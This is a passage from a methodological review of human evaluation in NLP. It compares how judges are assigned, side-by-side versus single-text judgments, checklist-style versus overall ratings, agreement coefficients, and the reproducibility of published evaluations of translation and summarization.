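An ordered pair of runs succeeds if every significant difference in the first run goes in the same direction in the second. Suppose run 1 ranks three systems A, B, C, with A significantly better than both others. Run 2 ranks them A, C, B, with A and C significantly better than B. With run 1 first, the pair succeeds, because A also ranks above B and C in run 2. With run 2 first, it fails, because B ranked above C in run 1. One of the two ordered pairs succeeds, so the stable ranking probability is 0.5.

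The measure gives no partial credit because Riley and colleagues wanted to focus on systems of similar quality. Some systems in their data were so far apart that nearly every study ranked them correctly, and those easy pairs dominate an average Kendall's tau. They tried about a dozen measures, and all led to the same recommendations.

The researchers simulated the studies because running hundreds of real ones would have cost far too much. For each simulated study, they drew a set of documents and picked one of the three existing ratings for each translation, following the rules of the design under test. They usually simulated 250 studies per design, in groups of 50 that used the same documents, and compared studies only within a group.

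The clearest gain came from giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same translator. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations without that restriction. To see why, suppose one translator scores the same work 0.5 points lower on average than another. If the harsher translator gets 60% of system X's documents and 40% of system Y's, X will look 0.1 points worse than Y even if they are equally good. That is more than the average gap of about 0.07 points between neighbours in the ranking among the 14 best German entries.

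Giving each translator the same number of documents from every system removes this bias, and it improved stability. It usually helped less than having one translator judge all of a document's translations, because a translator may also be unusually strict about one kind of text. When one person judges every version of that text, the strictness affects all the systems.

The best way to divide the work among translators was less clear. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for German, but for Chinese it was better if one translator did most of the work in each set of documents. Riley and colleagues say this is because the translators into Chinese agreed well over many documents but poorly over few, and equal shares gave each of them too few. The researchers still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the differences between judges.

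Subtracting each translator's average from their scores and dividing by the standard deviation also made the rankings more stable, mostly in studies that had ignored the advice on assigning texts.

For a fixed number of ratings, having one translator judge each text worked better than having two translators judge each of half as many texts. Differences between documents evidently added more noise than differences between translators. But a study with only one judge per text can't report agreement between judges. A researcher who also wants to measure agreement could have two people judge a small share of the texts.

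The simulations probably make every design look more repeatable than it is. With only three ratings to draw from, two simulated studies of the same documents will share about a third of their ratings, while a real second study would share none. This overlap should matter less when comparing designs. All the judges were experienced professionals using the same marking method. The results show that the assignment of texts has a large effect on a decomposed score, but not that it matters more than the choice between decomposed and overall scores.

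### Translations side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) varied both the question translators answered and how they saw the texts. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two translations without marking errors. The same three people judged each text in all three ways. To make the task hard, Song and colleagues chose systems of similar quality, in five pairs for Chinese to English and five for English to German.

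For each pair of translations, they recorded which one a translator's marks or choice favored, or whether the two tied.

| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Overall choice, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

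Translators who chose the better of two texts agreed with each other about as well as translators who marked errors in one text at a time. This is good evidence that small judgments don't always increase agreement. But when both methods showed the texts side by side, what translators were asked to do did affect agreement. For German, marking errors gave an alpha of 0.36, compared with 0.24 for choosing the better text.

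All three methods put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order. The overall choice reversed the order of the tenth pair, but the difference was too small to be significant. Song and colleagues argue that the overall choice, made on a five-point scale from one translation being "much better" to the other being "much better", is too coarse to detect small differences. Their tests only partly support this, since the overall choice separated more pairs of systems than either kind of error marking. They estimate that it also costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

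The side-by-side display had its largest effect on how consistently translators marked the same error. When two translations into English shared an error, a translator marked it consistently 27% of the time when seeing them separately and 68% of the time when seeing them side by side. For German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Translators were also more consistent across systems that never appeared together. Part of the improvement may come from experience, though, because the translators had marked the texts one at a time in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024.

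*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to as many as four translations at once, using a version of Error Span Annotation with scores from 0 to 100. Professional translators assessed ten Japanese translations of 38 English documents.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two judges' scores | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
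| 1 | 78 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 54 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59 | 19 | 1.6 |

Judging three translations at once took 31% less time than judging them one at a time, and the judges' scores were somewhat closer together. But judges also marked fewer errors, so some of the time saved may reflect less thorough reading. The ranking of systems was hardly more stable. When Zouhar and colleagues ranked the systems using random parts of the data, Kendall's tau with the full ranking averaged 0.80 for one translation at a time and 0.81 for three.

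The number of texts shown at once may even have changed the ranking. The human translation came fifth when judges saw one text at a time and third when they saw three or four. The scores were close enough that this could be chance, but it also fits Karpinska and colleagues' finding that workers noticed the weaknesses of GPT-2's stories more readily when they saw a human story beside them.

Comparison can introduce its own biases. Zouhar and colleagues found that showing a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a text's score by about half a point out of 100. This effect is small compared with most of the gaps between systems, and choosing at random which translations appear together spreads it evenly across systems.

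### How many judges a ranking needs

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, tested how repeatable judgments of whole summaries are when the study is large and well balanced. They took 100 news articles, each with four machine summaries and a human one. Crowd workers judged either coherence or repetition, and they either rated each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked the five summaries from best to worst. Each of these four combinations was a separate study with 60 workers, in groups of three who judged all the summaries of the same five articles.

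To estimate repeatability, Steen and Markert split each study into two halves that shared no workers or articles. They correlated the systems' scores between the halves and averaged the correlations over 1,000 random splits.

| | Alpha | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, ratings | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, rankings | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, ratings | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, rankings | 0.18 | 0.91 |

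The alphas are as low as those for many crowd ratings, yet the systems' scores were nearly the same in both halves. This strongly supports the view that a large enough study can produce repeatable scores even when raters agree little. However, the correlations cover only five systems, some with very different scores, so they are weaker evidence of whether closely matched systems would keep their order.

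Rankings worked better for coherence, while ratings worked better for repetition, probably because most summaries had no repetition. Workers can give all of these summaries a 7 when rating them, but have to invent an order when ranking them.

Steen and Markert also showed how a study with few judges can find differences that don't exist. Judges vary in how strict they are and in which system's style they like. If the same three people judge every summary, their tastes strongly affect each system's average, and adding more articles won't reduce that effect. When tastes vary independently, the average taste of three judges varies 58% as much as one person's, while the average taste of 60 judges varies 13% as much. Common significance tests miss this problem because they treat every rating as independent, even when hundreds come from the same three people.

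Steen and Markert fitted their ratings with a statistical model that gave each judge and each article its own effect on the scores. They then used the model to simulate studies in which the systems did not truly differ, so any significant difference was false. A proper test should find one in 5% of such studies. Ordinary tests found one in about 40% of them with three judges for all 100 articles, and still in about 8% with 60 judges. A test that allows for differences between judges avoids this problem, but with only a few judges it will often miss real differences between systems.

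Like Riley and colleagues, they found that a fixed budget is better spent on one judgment per summary than on several. This is compatible with Iskender and colleagues' advice to use seven workers per summary, because that advice is for scoring each summary accurately, not just each system.

### Choosing the judges

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2022) changed the raters but not the question. In a qualification test, 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers read three articles and answered yes-or-no questions about summaries of them. Only 26 passed the attention check and matched the researchers' answers closely enough. Those 26 could then rate 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well each captured the important information, and 12 finished. Finding each of the 12 cost about $43.

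In the main test, a new task, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much of a summary's information appeared in a reference summary, and how much of the reference's information appeared in the summary. Eight of the 12 qualified workers completed the task, and 276 workers who had taken no qualification test each did a small part of it.

| Judges | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Unscreened workers | 0.08 |
| Unscreened workers, after a statistical filter | 0.38 |
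| Workers who had passed both tests | 0.53 |

The filter, which estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of answers, discarded about 80% of the workers after the researchers had paid them. A stricter setting raised alpha to 0.75 but left ratings for only 18 of the 30 tasks. Removing workers who worked too fast or did fewer than three tasks had almost no effect.

The rise in agreement from 0.08 to 0.53 is about as large as the gap between similarity ratings and content units in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, where the workers stayed the same and the question changed. So the choice of judges can affect agreement as much as the choice of question, at least when the baseline is an unscreened crowd. The qualified workers also had more practice, since each did all 30 tasks and the others did about two each.

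Zhang and colleagues warn that workers may agree because they share a bias. The researchers' qualification test makes this more likely, because it selected workers whose answers matched the researchers' own. On the 40 summaries, the qualified workers agreed with one another more (alpha of 0.40) than three members of the researchers' laboratories did (0.20). The workers may have been better judges, or they may only have been more alike.

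### Reruns of published evaluations

ReproHum, a project that coordinates laboratories in several countries, provides the broadest evidence on repeatability. Its organizers choose published evaluations and ask two laboratories to rerun each one, usually for one quality on one dataset. The laboratories publish their results in a yearly exercise called ReproNLP. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compare the new scores with the originals.

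The table shows eleven of these evaluations. "Order kept" is the number of pairs of systems that each rerun put in the same order as the original study. "Spread" is the average variation in a system's score between runs, as a percentage of the score. Belz and Thomson call a spread of up to about 10 good and anything above about 30 poor.

| Question | Quality judged | Judges | Order kept | Spread |
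|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | Fluency of generated text | open crowd | 2 of 4; 2 of 4 | 22 |
| Better of two | Meaning kept in paraphrases | open crowd | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Better of two | Overall quality of summaries | 2 | 1 of 1; 0 of 1 | 34 |
| Best and worst of four | Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Ranking of three | Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 3 of 3; 1 of 3 | 28 |
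| Rating, 1 to 4 | Fluency of definitions | 2 | 3 of 3; 3 of 3 | 27 |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 | 12 of 21; 18 of 21 | 56 |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 3 of 3 | 26 |
| Rating, 1 to 7 | Clarity of descriptions | 60 | 12 of 15 | 3 |
| Rating, 0 to 100 | Meaning kept in restyled sentences | 6 | 6 of 15 | 30 |
| Yes or no | Whether a definition has errors | 2 | 1 of 3 | 59 |

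Across the reruns, comparisons between texts kept 27 of 34 orders (79%) and ratings kept 57 of 81 (70%). That difference depends on the paraphrase evaluation, because comparisons fall to 68% without it. The gap is larger when the same results are grouped by number of judges: evaluations with at least seven judges or an open crowd kept 83% of their orders, and those with six or fewer kept 66%. The third view predicts this, but eleven evaluations that differ in many other ways can't establish it. The spreads are even harder to compare across questions, because they depend on where each scale starts.

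Of the eleven evaluations, the one with a yes-or-no question had the largest spread. Two judges decided whether definitions of scientific terms contained any errors, and could look things up online. In the original study, both judges found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the rerun, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the clear differences between the systems disappeared. A narrow question evidently doesn't guarantee a repeatable answer when judges have different ideas of what counts as an error. But the judges answered only one question about each definition. None of the eleven evaluations used a score built from many small judgments per text, so they don't test how well such scores repeat.

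Two careful reruns of the same study can also contradict each other. In the evaluation of fact-checking explanations, judges ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims by how much of the important information they covered. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, confirmed the original order of all three kinds of explanation. The other laboratory confirmed the order for only one of the three pairs, and the kind that had originally come first came last in its judges' ranking. Both teams also recalculated the original scores from the raw answers, and their results matched neither the published figures nor each other.

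The meeting summaries show a similar split. The original judges gave the human-written summaries an average of 4.70 out of 5. One laboratory's judges gave them 4.60, but the other's gave them 2.40, lower than their scores for two of the machines. With only four judges and ten summaries per system, a few unusual judges can change the result. Belz and colleagues suggest that this may explain contradictory reruns in general, and they now check results by asking several language models to judge the same texts. They note that disagreement with the models doesn't mean a laboratory did poor work.

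### Why most studies cannot be rerun

To repeat an evaluation, a laboratory needs to know what the judges read, who they were and how the original researchers divided the texts among them. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarization systems, published from 2017 to 2019, and found that only 26 fully described this division, including six of the 49 that used crowd workers. Researchers may report that three people judged each of 100 summaries without saying whether the same three people judged them all or 300 people judged one each. Steen and Markert's simulations show that this difference can determine whether a statistically significant result is meaningful.

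Newer papers still leave out many details of how their studies were run. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. They looked for 20 details that matter for repeating a study, such as the number of judges, their pay and their instructions. The median paper gave seven of the 20, and none gave them all, even though any mention of a detail counted. About half described the instructions, and 23% didn't say how many judges took part. Among papers that gave a number, three was the most common. None used a power analysis, which estimates how many texts a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

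Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract similar details from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model's answers matched a checked set of human answers about as well as two human readers matched each other. The papers described 2,667 tasks in which people judged or labelled text. Whether the judges had any training was reported for only 18.7% of these tasks, and written guidelines were available for 34.1%.

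Researchers gave fewer details when they used people to evaluate a model than when they used them to build a dataset. Reporting improved until about 2022, when a major group of conferences introduced a checklist for authors, and more slowly after that. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect their figures are too favorable, because they searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mention human judgments.

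Missing details also affect how we should interpret the ReproNLP results. One team had to estimate the original scores for the restyled sentences by counting pixels in a bar chart, because the paper gave no numbers. The organizers first tried to settle every unclear point about the original studies, but this proved impossible, so they had both laboratories agree on substitutes for the missing details. These problems arose even though the organizers had chosen evaluations whose authors agreed to take part and supplied detailed information. Most published evaluations have no such record, and their results may well reproduce less closely than those of the eleven in the table.

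## Is the higher agreement real, or a product of averaging?

The case for small judgments rests mainly on agreement within single studies. A score built from small judgments can look steadier than an overall rating for three reasons. The questions may be clearer, so judges understand them in the same way. The score may average many answers, so errors cancel. Or the scores may fall in a narrow range, which leaves judges little room to differ. Only the first reason concerns the questions themselves. Researchers can also average overall ratings by hiring more judges, and a narrow range is not an advantage.

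### What averaging does

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how reliable an average will be:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one judgment, k is the number of judgments averaged, and R is the reliability of their average. Reliability in this sense is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. Alpha for numerical scores estimates roughly the same thing.

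Suppose a checklist has 16 questions, each with a reliability of only 0.20. The formula gives the total score a reliability of 16 × 0.20 / (1 + 15 × 0.20) = 3.2/4 = 0.80, which looks respectable even though the individual answers are unreliable.

Averaging also makes overall ratings more reliable. The similarity ratings that Liu and colleagues collected had an alpha of 0.27, compared with 0.76 for scores from content units. By the formula, averaging eight similarity ratings would give a reliability of 0.75, and averaging nine would give 0.77. About nine judges giving overall ratings could therefore match one judge checking content units.

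In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs, each rated for similarity by 13 people. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of 13 had 0.95. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two sets had an alpha of 0.57, while the averages had 0.94, and a prediction based on just two ratings per pair came very close to 0.94. They recommend reporting the reliability of both single ratings and averages, because the first describes the rating process and the second describes the data researchers use.

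The formula assumes that all the judgments measure the same thing and that their errors are independent. Thirteen strangers rating word pairs come close to meeting these assumptions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) treats the formula's result for its five LLM judges as an upper bound, because the judges come from different companies and may not be interchangeable.

One person answering 16 questions about one text is much further from the assumption of independent errors. A judge who confuses two characters in a story is likely to misjudge every clause about them, and a strict judge tends to say no to borderline cases. Psychologists have known since the 1920s about the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives its LLM judges one criterion at a time in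 its main runs.

Even a small error shared across a judge's answers limits the benefit of averaging them. Suppose 20% of the variation in each answer comes from the quality of the text, 10% from the judge's general impression of it, and 70% from errors that affect only that question. Averaging 16 answers by the same judge shrinks only the 70%. The reliability is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.70/16) = 0.58, compared with 0.80 if all the error were specific to each question. More questions could never raise it above 0.67, so adding a second judge would help more.

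The sum of many criteria can be useful even when raters agree poorly on many of them individually. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scoring students' written responses reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine. The paper still suggests using the sum of the criteria to describe a student's overall level.

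But combining separate scores can also lower agreement. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared single rubrics with split ones. On one task, Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's scores and people's was 0.536 with the single rubric and 0.167 with the split one. The study attributes the drop partly to how the separate scores were combined.

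### Why a small spread can mislead

The main result of Krishna and colleagues is that judging clause by clause cut the spread between judges on SQuALITY from 18.5 points to 6.8. A narrow range of scores could explain this drop.

Judges could match the lower figure without reading the summaries. If each judge randomly answers yes 90% of the time on 20 clauses, a realistic number for these summaries, the standard deviation of their scores is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) = 0.067, or 6.7 points out of 100. The scores cluster around 90 but contain no information about which summary is better.

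This measure put the overall ratings at a disadvantage. On the five-point scale used for PubMed, if two judges give the same score and the third is one step away, the standard deviation is already about 9 to 14 points out of 100, depending on how it is calculated. The average for whole-summary ratings on PubMed was about 12.

The spread between judges' scores indicates reliability only when compared with the differences between texts. If judges' errors have a standard deviation of 14 points and the summaries' true quality has a standard deviation of 25, the reliability is 25² / (25² + 14²), or 0.76. If those standard deviations fall to 7 and 5, the reliability drops to 0.34, even though the judges' errors have halved.

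The agreement figures that Krishna and colleagues reported for single clauses show that the higher agreement was real. Fleiss's kappa was 0.74 for SQuALITY and 0.53 for PubMed, far above chance. If most clauses were faithful, these figures also imply that judges said yes to roughly 64% of the SQuALITY clauses and 76% of the PubMed clauses, so the scores were less bunched than in the random example.

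The same figures suggest that errors were not independent. If they were, this much agreement on single clauses would produce a spread of about 5.5 points on SQuALITY and 6.6 on PubMed, given 20 clauses per summary. The observed spreads were 6.8 and about 8.3. We would expect this extra spread if each judge tended to be too strict or too lenient throughout a summary.

Agreement on clear questions also depended on who answered them. In a qualification test, Krishna and colleagues inserted errors into half the clauses and asked whether each clause was faithful to the story. Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Only freelancers who scored at least 85% could judge clauses in the main study. The people who gave overall ratings on PubMed had passed screening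 for other projects but not this test, so the selection of judges may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

### Narrower confidence intervals

Krishna and colleagues have a better reply to the objection about narrow ranges. They correlated the human scores with several automatic measures of summary quality and calculated 95% confidence intervals. On PubMed, the uncertainty in these correlations averaged 0.15 with clause scores and 0.35 with overall ratings.

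A correlation doesn't change when all the scores are compressed into half the range, so a narrow range can't explain this result. Random judges wouldn't produce it either, because their scores would rank the summaries differently each time and the correlations would vary.

However, the intervals show only how much the correlations depend on the judges. Krishna and colleagues kept the summaries fixed and repeatedly drew three judgments, with replacement, from the three available for each summary. The intervals therefore don't show how much the correlations would change with other summaries, which a researcher choosing an automatic measure also needs to know.

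The reply also doesn't answer the objection about averaging, because each clause score is already an average of many answers. If the width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judges, narrowing it from 0.35 to 0.15 takes about 5.4 times as many overall ratings, or 16 judges per summary instead of three. Small judgments got more information from each judge, but this comparison doesn't show whether they got more from each hour of work.

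### When nearly every answer is yes

When judges give the same answer to nearly every question, their agreement can look excellent by one measure and worthless by another. Suppose two judges check the same 100 clauses. Both say yes to 90, only the first says yes to another five, and only the second says yes to the remaining five. They agree on 90% of the clauses. But each says yes 95% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance under ordinary kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, which makes kappa slightly negative, about −0.05.

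| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Randolph's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers to the bridge questions | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90 shared yes answers, 10 disagreements | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

AC1, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet, assumes less chance agreement when one answer dominates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends it when one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through a similar case, in which two observers agree only when both give the same one of the two possible answers, never the other. Kappa is negative there too, while AC1 is close to the raw agreement.

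The right coefficient depends on how the answers will be used. The two judges agree that most of the clauses are fine, but each rejected five, with no overlap. If a laboratory wants to know which summaries have more errors, the rejections are the useful data, and kappa is the right coefficient because it shows that the judges agree on them no more than chance would predict.

A high AC1 also doesn't mean the same thing as an equally high kappa. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) compared assessments of 17 rheumatology articles on a 22-item reporting checklist. Overall agreement was 85.0% and AC1 was 0.826, which they called "almost perfect" on the usual scale for kappa. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients aren't comparable and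 that kappa's labels don't suit AC1.

A low kappa can mean that raters disagree or that nearly every answer got the same rating, and raw agreement helps to tell which. For *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), three people checked the steps in 28 model answers about possible money laundering. On the step called "Parse", they were unanimous in 27 cases, yet kappa was −0.01 because nearly every answer had passed. On "Match", kappa was almost as low, at 0.10, but the raters seriously disagreed, with one passing 54% of the answers and another 96%.

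### Student proposals graded on 36 criteria

The same dispute arises over a larger set of grades in *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026). Two instructors graded each of 55 draft research proposals by computer science students on 36 criteria, most of them worth 0 or 1 point. Agreement averaged 0.787 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but alpha averaged only 0.198. Zyska and colleagues prefer the first figure, because alpha can be misleading when almost every proposal gets the same score.

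The results for the separate criteria don't support the explanation that average alpha was low because nearly all the grades were the same. Alpha averaged 0.27 on the ten criteria where at least 90% of the grades were the same, and only 0.17 on the other 26. Grades for methodological detail were almost evenly split, with 53% zeros and 47% ones. The instructors gave the same grade on that criterion 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance, and alpha was −0.01.

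The agreement of 0.787 is only slightly higher than chance. If instructors had assigned scores at random, at the rates observed for each criterion, their agreement would have averaged about 0.74. Chance agreement is this high partly because two instructors who are one point apart on a criterion with three possible scores still get 0.75.

These grades also contain errors that don't cancel out when the scores are added up. The instructors who graded during the course were told to resolve doubts in the student's favour, because real marks were at stake, but those who regraded the drafts afterwards had no such instruction. The first group gave an average of 0.16 points more per criterion, which adds up to nearly six points out of 42, or slightly less after a cap on the methodology points. Adding more criteria of the same kind would have widened the gap.

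### Why the content-unit result mostly survives

Averaging can't explain the high agreement that Liu and colleagues found with content units, because alpha was almost as high for the single answers as for the summary scores. The best evidence that clearer questions increase agreement is the difference between 0.75 for one small judgment and 0.27 for one similarity rating, because both figures measure agreement on single judgments.

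Averaging helped little, although the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a large gain. A typical CNN/DailyMail reference has 11 units, and for 11 judgments with a reliability of 0.75 each, the formula gives 0.97. But it assumes that all the judgments measure one quality, and content units are about different facts. Knowing whether a summary gives the cost of the bridge repairs is little help in predicting whether it mentions the shopkeepers. When the facts are unrelated, averaging shrinks the real differences between summaries as fast as it shrinks the errors, so reliability doesn't improve. Errors shared across one worker's answers would also hold it down.

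Differences in how often facts appear could still have raised alpha for the single answers. Suppose half the facts appear in 90% of summaries and the other half in 10%. Two judges who ignore the summaries and say yes at random at those rates will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Yes and no are equally common overall, so chance agreement is 50% and alpha is (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64. This alpha reflects only the judges' agreement about which facts are common, so it isn't evidence that they can tell which summary is better.

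The collection contains facts of both kinds. In the example about the collision between Ospina and Oscar, both summaries shown include the fact that Chelsea got no penalty, and neither includes the fact that Didier Drogba replaced Oscar. The summary scores have a related problem, because every system tends to score well on an article whose reference contains only obvious facts. Such differences between articles may have helped the similarity ratings less, because workers rated all the systems' summaries of an article in one task and could compare them.

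Researchers could test this with the published annotations by calculating alpha separately for each fact, across the systems that summarized the same article. Alpha would then measure only whether workers agreed about which summaries contained that fact. It would probably fall. But the workers had the summaries in front of them and had passed a qualification test, so they are unlikely to have agreed only about which facts were common.

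### Comparing the methods at equal cost

A fair comparison would give both methods the same texts, the same pool of judges and the same budget, with half the judges starting on each method. The budget should include the time spent reading the source and writing the questions. The comparison would report the reliability of a single judgment and of the final score each method produces within that budget. It would also need to report the split between yes and no answers, the raw agreement, and how well judges agreed about different summaries of the same source.

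Liu and colleagues' pay rates allow a rough comparison at equal cost. Workers received between $0.15 and $0.55 for checking one summary against its units, and between $1 and $3 for a rating task. If a rating task covered all 12 systems, one rating cost between $0.08 and $0.25. At the midpoints of these pay ranges, one worker's check costs as much as about two similarity ratings, which have a combined reliability of 0.43. At the highest pay for a check and the lowest for a rating task, it costs as much as between six and seven ratings, with a reliability of about 0.71.

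Content units still have the higher agreement in both cases, at 0.76, but their lead is much smaller than comparing 0.76 with 0.27 suggests. Writing them also took two to five minutes per reference, which is at most 25 seconds per summary when the same units are used to score 12 systems. With only two systems, the time per summary would be six times as long.

Adding judges takes more time when documents are long, because each new judge has to read the source. A story in SQuALITY has about 5,200 words, which takes more than 20 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In a separate test by Krishna and colleagues, the median time per clause was 41 seconds, so 20 clauses would take about 14 minutes. Once someone has read the story, asking them about each clause may well be cheaper than paying several more people to read it and give one rating each.

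Researchers can count exactly how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, an LLM judge uses. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a reference text supported an answer. On the ASQA dataset, all four models were 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they judged the answer as a whole than when they split it into separate claims, and they used 65 to 81 fewer tokens per judgment. On another dataset, splitting the answer was at least as accurate for every model and used 8 to 28 fewer tokens.

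## Which qualities can be split into small judgments?

Most of the evidence for small judgments so far concerns facts, such as whether a summary mentions a fact or whether the source supports a clause. Facts are easy to check one at a time, so higher agreement on them may not carry over to relevance or coherence. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested three qualities with the same judges and texts, and the results differed for each.

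### Medical answers, whole and by sentence

Bologna and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had three answers, one from a physician and one each from the language models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians hired through a freelance site rated the answers, with three rating each answer. They rated correctness (whether the answer fits current medical knowledge), relevance (whether it addresses the patient's question) and whether it communicates risks.

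Every physician rated each assigned answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence, giving the overall rating first for some answers and the sentence ratings first for others. This avoids the weakness in the study by Qin and colleagues, whose experts always gave the overall score first.

For the sentence ratings, the physicians saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted, and rated up to six randomly chosen sentences. Both methods used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree", which Bologna and colleagues later collapsed to three points. They also used the sentence ratings to give each answer a yes-or-no verdict on each quality. An answer counted as incorrect if any rated sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any was relevant, and as addressing risks if any addressed them.

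| Randolph's kappa | Whole answer | Sentences, three points | Sentences, combined into yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The rise for correctness is weaker evidence than it looks, because Randolph's kappa is high whenever nearly all ratings are the same. The sentence-based correctness scores averaged about 0.97 out of 1. If two physicians each rated a random 97% of answers as correct, their kappa would be 0.88, the same as the observed value. The physicians may still have agreed about which answers contained errors, but we can't tell from this kappa.

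The drop in agreement on relevance is too large to dismiss, but the wording of the question may explain it. Bologna and colleagues define a relevant answer as one that addresses all of the patient's concerns. A single sentence rarely does that, so a strict physician could reject most sentences in a good answer, while a lenient one could accept any sentence on the topic. Consistent with this explanation, physicians agreed only about 65% of the time on whether an answer had even one relevant sentence among those they rated.

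Splitting the patient's question might work better than splitting the answer. One patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she got pregnant. A grader could check whether the answer deals with each concern, using a checklist like those that Qin and colleagues based on users' requests.

For risks, the two sentence-based kappas, 0.43 and 0.27, come from almost the same raw agreement, 62% and 64%. They differ because Randolph's kappa assumes that judges who guess will agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. The apparent improvement therefore depends on how researchers combine the ratings.

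The physicians also rated six answers a second time at the end of the study. On correctness, they matched their own earlier ratings 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences. On relevance, they matched 86% of the time for whole answers and 64% for sentences, and on risks, 47% for whole answers and 67% for sentences. These differences are uncertain because the whole-answer figures come from only 36 repeated ratings.

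Rating a whole answer took 239 seconds on average, compared with 460 seconds for the sentences. Bologna and colleagues suggest halving the work by rating three sentences instead of six. In random samples of the existing ratings, scores from three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with scores from all six. But the three sentences are part of the six, so the correlation would be about 0.7 even if sentence ratings were pure noise. A stronger argument is that, with three sentences, the physicians' scores still varied less than whole-answer ratings did for correctness and risks, and only slightly more for relevance. The time saved is less certain, since a physician has to read the full answer in either case.

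### Does it matter where the evidence is?

Bologna and colleagues think a quality splits well when the evidence for it is in one place. For example, a physician can check a statement about a drug's side effects without weighing the rest of the answer. The researchers expect relevance to split badly because it depends on several parts of the text. They expect the same problem when judging whether a warning is missing, since no single sentence shows the omission.

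Missing information doesn't always cause this problem. The therapists in the study by Shah and colleagues agreed far more on completeness when they had a list of what to look for. Bologna and colleagues suggest a checklist of risks as a next step.

But professionals may not share the priorities of whoever writes the checklist. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria written by experts. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that these answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. The answers may have missed some criteria because they were short, but the result suggests that a practising doctor would leave out much of what the lists require.

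Two studies found that judges agreed more about coherence when they worked through a text in pieces, although coherence depends on how sentences fit together and so might be expected to split badly too. In the first, *SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), three crowd workers rated the coherence of 100 long machine-written summaries on a five-point scale, and alpha was only 0.19. When workers then went through summaries of books and films a few sentences at a time and marked specific errors, alpha was 0.69 for whether a passage contained any coherence error and 0.59 for whether a single sentence did. Agreement was lower for single sentences, perhaps because workers who noticed the same problem sometimes marked different neighbouring sentences.

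The comparison gave error marking two advantages. The workers who marked errors had passed a qualification task and received individual feedback on it. The summaries also averaged about 30 coherence errors each and may all have seemed fairly incoherent, which would make them hard to tell apart with an overall rating.

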